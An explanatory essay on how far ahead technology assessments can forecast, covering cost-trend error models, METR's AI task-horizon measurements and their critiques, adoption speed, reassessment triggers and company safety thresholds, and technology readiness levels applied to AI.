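Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly a trend in a technology's cost becomes unreliable for long-range forecasts. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount, the trend, plus a random shock. They used the logarithm so that equal steps represent equal percentage changes. The typical size of the shocks is the volatility, K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs continue from their new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

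A forecaster estimates the trend by averaging the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 years of data, and extends it τ years into the future. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats this error every year for τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives the expected squared error:

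K²(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 10, the bracket equals 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead and 10 + 10 = 20 for one ten years ahead. The squared error is therefore about 18 times larger at ten years, and the typical error, which is its square root, is about 4.3 times larger. At 20 years the typical error is about 7.4 times its one-year value. The shocks contribute most of the error up to ten years, and the misjudged trend contributes most after that.

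A longer record helps, but only up to a point. With only four yearly changes, the typical error at ten years is 5.3 times the one-year error, and the forecaster's estimate of K is also very poor. With 33 yearly changes the ratio falls to about 3.6, but it would still be 3.2 if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly.

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated that cost fell by about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.15. With m = 10, the typical error is about 17% after one year and roughly a factor of two after ten. The central forecast would put panels at 37% of today's price in ten years, with a typical range from 19% to 72%. Even with a range this wide, a government could conclude that prices will probably fall a good deal.

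Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from each past date and comparing them with what happened next. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version of the model implies, apparently because unusually good or bad years tend to come in succession. A version that allows for this fitted the data well.

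The formula's main assumption is that the trend and the volatility stay constant. Farmer and Lafond knew that trends sometimes break, and several clear breaks in their data contributed to the errors they measured. Their forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, which is decent evidence that trends were fairly steady for the average technology in their sample. But if a particular trend has just broken, the formula will understate the error, and more old data may make the forecast worse.

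The sample also favours predictable technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. The remaining 53 all had a cost record, so the results don't measure how well people foresee inventions. They also don't cover adoption or social effects, which assessors usually want to know about.

Checking a forecast with a second trend method offers little protection against error. The best-known alternative is Wright's law, which ties cost to the total number of units produced so far instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so a forecaster should not treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

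Forecasters can still use the formula to calculate an upper limit on the horizon. Suppose a decision maker can tolerate a typical error of a factor of two in cost, and the forecaster has data on ten yearly changes. With Farmer and Lafond's volatility estimates, the limit is about ten years for solar panels, five for transistors and less than one for DNA sequencing. Allowing for the doubled squared errors in the real data shortens these limits. Technologies that improved faster were generally also more volatile, so their limits tend to be shorter.

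Computing forecasts, which have a good record, were about what would exist by a given date. For such forecasts, the error in years matters more than the error in cost. Dividing the typical cost error at ten years by the yearly trend converts it into years of progress: about two for transistors, four for DNA sequencing and seven for solar panels. For primary aluminium, which became only about 2% cheaper each year, the result is 18 years. A fast trend can therefore make the date of a milestone easier to predict even when the cost in a given year is harder to predict.

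## Time horizons when AI capability and AI adoption move at different speeds

AI capability changes faster than most technologies, and much faster than aluminium smelting. If present knowledge lets assessors forecast across a certain amount of change, however many years that change takes, they should look fewer years ahead for AI.

This is a good argument, but it requires a way to measure change. Farmer and Lafond could use cost because a solar panel does much the same job from one decade to the next. A language model from 2026 does jobs that no model could do in 2019 at any price, so assessors need some measure of capability. They also need to know whether the effects they care about change with capability or with adoption, meaning actual use by people and organisations.

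### METR's task horizon

The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. "Task horizon" is a safer name, because "time horizon" can also mean how far ahead a forecast looks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The staff collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. They pay professionals to do most of the tasks and average the times of the successful attempts. Then they run an AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

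ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side of the equation is zero, so the task horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If t is in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same agent's task horizon at 80% success is about 24 minutes.

A two-hour task horizon means that an agent has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance is an average, and the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose task horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours is the time needed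 by someone new to the project, like a freelancer, who takes longer than a colleague who knows the code.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a task horizon of about 30 seconds. It lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, at roughly 16 hours.

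The latest values are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because METR can measure a model's limit precisely only with tasks that the model fails, and few such tasks were left. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, 31 had human times of eight hours or more, but only five of those times were measured and the rest were estimated.

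The same January update put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

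*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

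### Where extrapolation stops being informative

The table shows how much the task horizon would grow if each doubling time continued.

| Doubling time | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 6 times | 11 times | 380 times | 145,000 times |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 18 times | 48 times | 16,000 times | 240 million times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 71 times | 290 times | 1.5 million times | 2 trillion times |

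The first row is 2 raised to the number of doublings in the forecast horizon, which is the horizon divided by the doubling time. One year contains 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings, which gives roughly 3.3. Ten years contain about 17.1, which gives 145,000.

Starting from 16 hours, the slowest trend reaches tasks of about a month's work after two years, three years' work after five, and more than 1,100 years' work for one person after ten. It is hard to say what a task of that last size would be, because METR counts something as a single task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, and people do not take on indivisible jobs that large.

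The ten-year figure is also sensitive to rounding. METR describes its 196-day estimate as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Using 196 days instead of seven months gives growth by a factor of about 400,000 over ten years, rather than 145,000. After one year, the difference is only about 10%.

Statistical uncertainty has a similar effect. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Over one year, that interval implies growth by a factor of 5 to 11, a range narrow enough for planning. Over five years, it implies growth by a factor of 2,600 to 136,000.

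Dates are easier to forecast than levels here, as they were for computing costs. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings, which would take 1.7 years at the fastest of the three rates and 4.1 years at the slowest. Extrapolating from May 2026 therefore puts year-long tasks on this kind of test between early 2028 and mid-2030. This range is fairly narrow for an official deciding when to have a law ready, but it depends on one of the three trends continuing.

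Even a forecast for the same year can become outdated quickly. In January 2026, when the best model had a task horizon of about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and her original range may still prove right.

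### How far to trust the measure

The table treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026 by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, showed that this is doubtful. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Their models predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight-line version on all 12 scoring measures they used.

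In METR's task set, half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

This correction mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models, which had task horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and makes almost no difference for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results nearly matched METR's chart. METR therefore seems to have measured general ability on its tasks quite well, but its conversion of that ability into minutes or hours is less reliable.

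The critique is more damaging to long extrapolations. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with length beyond about 30 hours, where the current tasks end. If difficulty levels off again for a stretch, the task horizon could jump from a week to several months with little real progress, and if it rises steeply, real progress might barely raise the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks represent real work. Witkin disputes this in *Against the METR graph*. Very few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require using resources economically, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR acknowledges these differences. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample.

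Data from inside AI companies support part of this objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, since an expert who knows a project is faster than a newcomer, but Naam's gap is larger than the tenfold difference that people had assumed.

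Naam also finds that the 80% figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a success rate of about 23% more than doubled in seven months. An assessor could reasonably use these lower rates for work that someone checks afterwards. The 80% figure is more relevant to work that has to be right the first time, though it may still be too lenient.

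The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 is a second sign of how fast AI capability is advancing, and it doesn't depend on human working time. Players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

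That is a huge change in eight months, but it can't be turned into a growth rate, because a score has a floor and a ceiling and moves fastest while models pass through the range of difficulty the designers happened to choose. It does show how quickly a description of AI can go out of date. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), listed February 2026 scores of roughly 85% and 70% for two models on the predecessor test, ARC-AGI-2. Yet a table in the report's next chapter still described the leading models as well below expert level on that test.

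### The case for keeping longer horizons

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that society will feel the effects of AI over decades. A new method first has to become a product. People then have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from it. Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and production lines.

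Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive. If they are right, the older forecast horizons of 10 or 20 years may still suit questions about employment, schools or the courts, even though nobody can forecast model capabilities that far ahead.

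Current adoption figures fit this argument fairly well. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fortune in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures include any use of AI, so a firm whose owner drafts letters with a chatbot can count the same as one that has reorganised every department.

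Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% said at least a few times a year and 16% said daily. The 53% figure gets more attention, but it includes people who use AI only a few times a year and have probably not changed how they work.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring consequences. It found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. But profit is a narrow measure, since an AI system can mistreat job applicants without affecting profit.

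Of these figures, only McKinsey's flat share and the Census Bureau's gradual rise show how fast adoption is moving. They don't show why it is slow, and the choice of horizon depends heavily on the reason. If managers, unions, insurers and regulators need years to adjust, a better model will change little in the short term. But if firms are holding back because today's models are not good enough, a better one could lead many of them to adopt AI at once.

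Evidence supports both explanations. Faster, Please! describes companies that are reluctant to rely on AI even as its measured autonomy rises. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from her own organisation, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Managers who wait for better models may therefore have judged the current ones correctly.

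Adoption is also much faster in AI companies than elsewhere. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. These researchers build the next models, so their rapid adoption can speed up the development of capabilities that everyone else adopts later.

Distant effects can be hard to predict even when adoption is slow. If hospitals take eight years to let AI systems handle referrals, they will then be using that year's systems, and an assessor can predict little about those by extrapolating from today's. The assessor can foresee things that change more slowly, such as how long it takes to train staff, who carries liability and how often hospitals replace their record systems. A ten-year assessment of hospitals is worthwhile if it concentrates on these and treats the quality of the AI as an open question.

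Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, relies on the same kind of inertia to forecast how many AI systems with mind-like traits people will use. He trusts current trends until about 2030 because, he argues, companies and governments cannot redirect their plans and carry them out in less than five years, and norms change slowly. After 2030, each period depends on choices made in the one before. He still continues his estimates to 2050, with a range that covers several orders of magnitude.

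### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the delay between research and use. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he points out that companies that conduct or finance AI research already own the software that much of society depends on. They can add a new model to an office program or a voice assistant through an ordinary software update, which gives billions of people access to it. Start-ups also build products for models that don't exist yet, so that the products are ready when a good enough model arrives.

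The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, Facebook could take an advance in click prediction presented at a conference and deploy it to 700 million users within months.

Lazar is right about access, but Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on what happens after people have it. An update can put a better model into every tax office overnight without changing any office's procedures. But some effects don't depend on institutions changing their procedures. If a new model is better at writing fraudulent messages or gives worse advice to people in distress, the harm can begin on the day of the update. Lazar expects an uneven pattern, with lags in some areas and very rapid deployment in others.

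The right time horizon therefore depends on the effect being assessed. Assessors should use a short horizon, and revise it often, for effects that an update can cause directly, such as fraud, cyberattacks and changes in a chatbot's behaviour. The case for a longer horizon is much stronger for effects that depend on reorganising work or changing the law.

Lazar proposes a "technological horizon", the boundary of the possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and about present social, political and economic structures. It has no fixed length in years. A future lies within the horizon if its AI systems are plausible extensions of today's and the world around them is still recognisable.

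He gives a reason for each condition. If the AI is purely imaginary, nothing limits the speculation, and nobody can influence the design of a system that has no predecessor today. If the surrounding world has also changed, an assessor has to invent a whole society before asking how AI would affect it.

Within this boundary, Lazar asks assessors to identify features of a likely system that make particular harms or benefits more probable, rather than to predict how everything will turn out. His example is AI agents arriving in an economy dominated by a few large platform companies. He argues that the agents will probably concentrate power further, because the companies that run them will stand between people and much of what people do. Other forces could outweigh this tendency.

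The idea improves on a fixed number of years because it ties the limit to what assessors know. It also answers Nordmann's complaint about treating remote possibilities as facts, since each projection stays conditional. But two assessors could apply Lazar's definition carefully and reach limits decades apart. Lazar thinks that even transformative AI, which would rapidly change almost every part of society, is probably within the technological horizon. He expects it to resemble today's systems in design and to arrive in a world much like the present one, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

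Lazar's two conditions are also in tension when AI improves quickly, because the more a plausible extension of today's AI can do, the less likely society is to stay recognisable for long. The conditions work best for the first months or years after a new capability appears, before institutions have reacted to it.

### Replacing dates with triggers

If assessors can't predict how many years a forecast will stay valid, they can set reassessment triggers, which are observable events, chosen in advance, that would lead them to redo the assessment. For example, a report on AI in tax offices might stand until an agent completes a full audit without help in an independent test, or until a tenth of offices let agents send decisions without review. The first trigger concerns capability and the second adoption, so assessors don't have to choose one speed for both.

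Fixed assessment schedules are slow compared with AI progress. During an 18-month study like those the Office of Technology Assessment produced, the task horizon grows about sixfold if it doubles every seven months, and about 18-fold at the rate since 2023. The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Two short updates came out in autumn 2025 because a year was too long to wait.

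Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. Because no single indicator is good enough, they recommend following several continuously, including task horizons, scores on tests that developers cannot see in advance, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

They also match the type of evidence to the decision. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Policies on jobs and training can respond to observed changes in employment, wages and productivity. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. They caution, however, that governments need years to set up retraining and stronger unemployment insurance, and so must build these before those economic changes appear.

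RAND's two example triggers are:

- AI systems show that they can complete software projects of several weeks on their own
- AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research

Either event would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

Whether anyone has met the first trigger depends on what counts as showing the capacity. On METR's measure, 16 hours is about two working days. Naam quotes an extrapolation from another index that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week. By those figures, nobody has met the trigger. However, Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that in late 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a model that worked alone for more than 30 hours and built a workplace chat application. A human programmer might well need weeks to do that. RAND specified no success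 rate, so a single impressive demonstration might be enough, and someone could argue that the first trigger had been met before the report came out.

The second trigger has probably not fired, but the available figures don't measure agents' share of all research. OpenAI's 46% is its agents' success rate on tasks of a certain length, and their results range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. OpenAI says that humans remain central to its research. To calculate the agents' share, someone would have to decide whether to count tasks, hours or results. Agents could complete most of the tasks while people still did the few that determined whether a project succeeded.

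### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies already use something like reassessment triggers. Their safety frameworks name levels of capability at which the companies promise stronger safeguards, whereas a reassessment trigger requires only a new study. Both depend on someone noticing that the event has happened.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when its AI doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years' worth into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a much higher threshold for its most serious level. One way to reach it was to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time a comparable advance took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

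In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had not reached its threshold, and METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company to check. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main result, published on November 5, was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

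METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, just below Anthropic's line of twice that rate, while all causes together would have reached it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line. A more exact number alone cannot settle the dispute, because the range includes two however it is interpreted, and people first have to agree on what to count.

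METR and Naam also disagree about what caused the change. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it.

### When triggers fail

A trigger needs a reliable measurement, and AI benchmarks quickly become less informative. When MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to the level of human experts, and newer models then clustered near the top. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years. Once a test becomes a target, developers may also train models for it, deliberately or not, which raises scores more than ability.

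A model's score can depend heavily on the testing conditions. If a government had set a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as a trigger, GPT-6.2 Astra would have met it on the adapted setup but fallen almost 20 points short on the standard one. A usable trigger has to specify the setup, the success rate and who runs the test.

Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, calling it proprietary and potentially useful to competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had access only because Anthropic allowed it. OpenAI has proposed legally requiring companies to track and publish indicators of how much AI speeds up their research. That would help, although the companies would still be producing the numbers.

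A trigger can also fire too late. METR's evidence from Anthropic covered three unreleased models, all better than any public model. A trigger based on public models would have missed them. METR also needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some models altogether. From May until the November update, its chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview.

Assessors can allow for delay by setting the trigger earlier than the event that worries them. Suppose a ministry needs 18 months to prepare new rules and wants them in place before AI agents can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours. It can calculate the trigger by dividing 167 by the factor by which it expects the task horizon to grow in 18 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger is 28 hours. At the faster rate since 2023, it is 9 hours.

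Neither number works well in practice. METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure a time horizon of 28 hours. Opus 4.6 had apparently passed 9 hours by February 2026, but its confidence interval began at 5 hours, so it may not have. The ministry would have faced the Collingridge dilemma again, on a scale of months. It could have acted on weak evidence, or waited for good evidence and had too little time left.

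This is a reason to attach a small response to an early trigger. If the trigger only leads a small team to review an old report, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work. If it leads to a binding restriction, a false alarm may burden small firms and block useful products. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" because people find it hard to specify thresholds in advance and argue about their significance once they are reached. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically.

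A trigger also covers only events that somebody anticipated, so it is safer to have each assessment expire after, say, a year even if no trigger has fired. For fast-moving capabilities, the trigger will usually come first. For slower effects, such as changes in employment, the annual review may find little to revise, and the longer forecast can be kept.

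## Readiness levels and what they measure in AI

An assessor may be able to judge how mature a technology is now even without being able to predict how many years away it is. The usual measure is the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale that runs from a basic scientific finding to a system in regular use. NASA developed the scale for planning space missions, and John Mankins, who worked there, published the standard definitions in 1995. The European Commission later adapted them for Horizon 2020, its research funding programme.

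### The nine levels and their thresholds

*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the levels to AI. The table gives the Commission's names for the levels, with an imaginary fruit-picking robot as the example.

| TRL | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | A paper shows that a camera can tell ripe fruit from unripe |
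| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Engineers describe a robot that would use this |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | A robot arm picks single fruits on a bench |
| 4 | Validated in the lab | Camera, arm and software work together in the lab |
| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | The same parts work in a test greenhouse |
| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | A full prototype picks fruit in the greenhouse |
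| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | The prototype picks fruit on a working farm |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | The final model passes its performance and safety tests |
| 9 | System proven in an operational environment | Growers use it for their harvests |

A relevant environment is one that resembles or simulates the conditions of real use. An operational environment is the real thing.

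One use of readiness thresholds is to decide which technologies to study. Frost and Sullivan, a market research firm, screens technologies from TRL 3 upwards. ETICA similarly requires that a technology be past the purely conceptual stage.

The other purpose is to decide when to commit money. The US Defense Department has usually required TRL 6 before a major weapons programme enters full development. GAO has long recommended waiting for TRL 7, because programmes that start with immature technology tend to run late and over budget.

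It makes sense that the threshold for study is lower, because studying a technology that never matures wastes some staff time, while building a weapon around it can waste billions. AI gives assessors another reason to start early. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that large technology companies can take a new technique from a low TRL to a working product in less than a year, as Google did with BERT in its search engine. An assessor who waited for TRL 7 might have only a few months before millions of people were using the product.

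A threshold can also distort research. Many European funding calls specify a TRL for applicants to reach. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that this tempts applicants to solve a very narrow version of a problem with ad hoc adjustments, because a narrow version reaches a high TRL sooner.

The levels are ordinal, so they rank maturity without measuring the distance between levels. TRL 6 is more mature than TRL 5, but the step between them may take a month or a decade, and it need not resemble the step from 7 to 8. An average of several TRLs therefore has no clear meaning, although people often calculate one. Being at TRL 6 also doesn't imply any particular probability of reaching TRL 9. To forecast a date, an assessor needs other evidence, such as how long similar technologies took to make the same step.

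### The readiness-versus-generality chart

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) developed a method for rating AI in the first edition of *AI Watch*, which covered 12 technologies (the 2022 edition covered 16). Their main insight was that nobody can give machine translation a technology readiness level (TRL) without saying what it has to be able to do, because the term covers both phrasebook apps and systems that translate novels.

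They chose technologies from seven branches of AI, such as perception, planning and robotics, and split each technology into levels of generality, meaning the range of tasks and settings over which the system has to work. Each level was meant to include everything in the one below it. They then gave every level a TRL based on research papers and products. They rated the most advanced company or research team in the world instead of the average one, because competitors copy digital technology quickly. A panel of specialists reviewed the ratings, which have error bars where the evidence was thin or the reviewers disagreed.

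The result is a chart with generality along the bottom and readiness up the side. In the 2022 chart for home cleaning robots, robots that vacuum a floor were at TRL 9, since people could buy them in any electronics shop. Robots for a single chore that involves handling objects, such as folding laundry, were at TRL 3. A robot that could do most of the housework was at TRL 1. The line through these points falls steeply as generality increases, and the lines on most of the other charts fall too.

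Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also used the shape of the line for forecasting. They thought a gentle slope was more promising than a sudden drop, because a drop suggests that fundamental research is missing. This is hard to defend because both axes are ordinal, so steepness has no fixed meaning. Adding an intermediate level can turn a sudden drop into a gentler slope without any change in the technology. The researchers knew this, and suggested that adding such levels might help the field find a way to progress. That is good advice for planning research, but a slope that depends on the choice of levels is a poor basis for a forecast.

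The review was also not fully independent. Most of the panel worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València, as did three of the 2022 edition's nine authors, one of whom was also on the panel. The authors accepted that a larger group using a method such as Delphi would give more robust ratings.

### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars the authors had a ready-made scale, the six levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International.

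| SAE level | What the car does | TRL in 2020 | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the driver does all the driving | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Does both, while the driver supervises | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions; the driver takes over on request | 8 | 5 to 9 |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and can stop safely without help | 5 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | Drives wherever a skilled person could | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |

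The ratings for levels 3 and 4 show how much judgement goes into a TRL. In 2020 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave level 3 a TRL of 8 in their text but 5 to 7 in the chart's caption. In 2022 they wrote that no commercial level 4 system existed and that TRL 5 was the most typical rating. A few paragraphs later they described Waymo's taxis, which had been carrying the public around suburbs of Phoenix without a driver since late 2020. Their own rule was to rate the most advanced company, so they should have put level 4 at TRL 8 or 9, at least in sunny suburbs.

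The SAE levels are also an awkward measure of generality, because they describe how much the driver has to do, not how many places the car can go. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave the example of a lane-keeping system that is level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain or fog.

Law also affected the ratings, even though the report excluded regulatory delays from its scope. Audi presented a level 3 system for traffic jams in 2017 but could not bring it to market, largely because there was no clear legal framework for selling it. Japan approved a similar system from Honda in November 2020, and the report rated traffic-jam systems at TRL 9 because of this approval. The rating therefore partly measured Japanese law.

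In the 2010s, the industry and the press commonly expected self-driving cars within five to ten years. Some articles promised that by 2020 everyone would be a "permanent backseat driver", according to the 2020 edition. Brey and colleagues blame the error on the neglect of roads and regulation. They recommend roadmaps, which set out the developments a technology depends on, and use self-driving vehicles as their example. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put more weight on the driving itself, which has to be extremely reliable. Even simple parts of it, such as tracking surrounding vehicles, turned out to be much harder than people had thought.

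Each explanation fits part of the history. Audi faced legal obstacles, but Waymo had permission to operate in Arizona and still limited its cars to a small area and dry weather.

Readiness levels would not have prevented the mistake. Google had prototypes on public roads by 2015, which a careful rater could have put at TRL 7 for easy conditions. The remaining two levels took about five years in one part of Phoenix and longer everywhere else. By spring 2025, Waymo was reporting more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in a handful of American cities, which is plainly TRL 9 for level 4 automation in those cities. This doesn't settle the rating for level 5, which the paper describes as badly defined because nobody can test a car in unlimited conditions.

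### Massive multimodal models

The 2022 edition added a chart for "massive multimodal models", meaning language models trained on enormous collections of text and, in some cases, images, sound or other data. Its main example was GPT-3.

The chart had three levels of generality. The lowest was the ability to do many different language tasks, which already had high readiness. The middle level added other kinds of input and task, such as pictures and sound, and the chart placed it at TRL 3 to 5. The evidence for this rating included DALL-E, an early OpenAI system that drew pictures from written descriptions. The highest level was reasoning and common sense, including planning and an understanding of cause and effect. The chart placed it at TRL 1 to 3, and the paper noted that language models tended to predict the next small step without planning the whole task.

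These ratings were probably fair at the time, but they were soon out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by autumn 2023 paying customers could show it photographs and talk to it. The middle level had gone from laboratory work to a mass-market product in less than two years.

The top level is harder to rate today. Programmers use agents that plan and carry out tasks lasting hours, so planning has reached TRL 9 in software. But the level also includes understanding physical objects and other people's thoughts, and a system can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. Grouping them might have worked when all of them were at an early stage of research, but it is not very useful now that some are in products.

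### What the forecasts got right and wrong

*AI Watch* gives short- and mid-term forecasts in both editions, although it admits that people are still "terribly bad" at predicting AI products. It does not define "short" or "mid-term" in years, so the forecasts can only be scored roughly.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made a good forecast for speech recognition. They wrote that larger models and datasets would solve the problems of noise and unfamiliar accents in the short or medium term. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and handled noise and unfamiliar accents much better than earlier systems.

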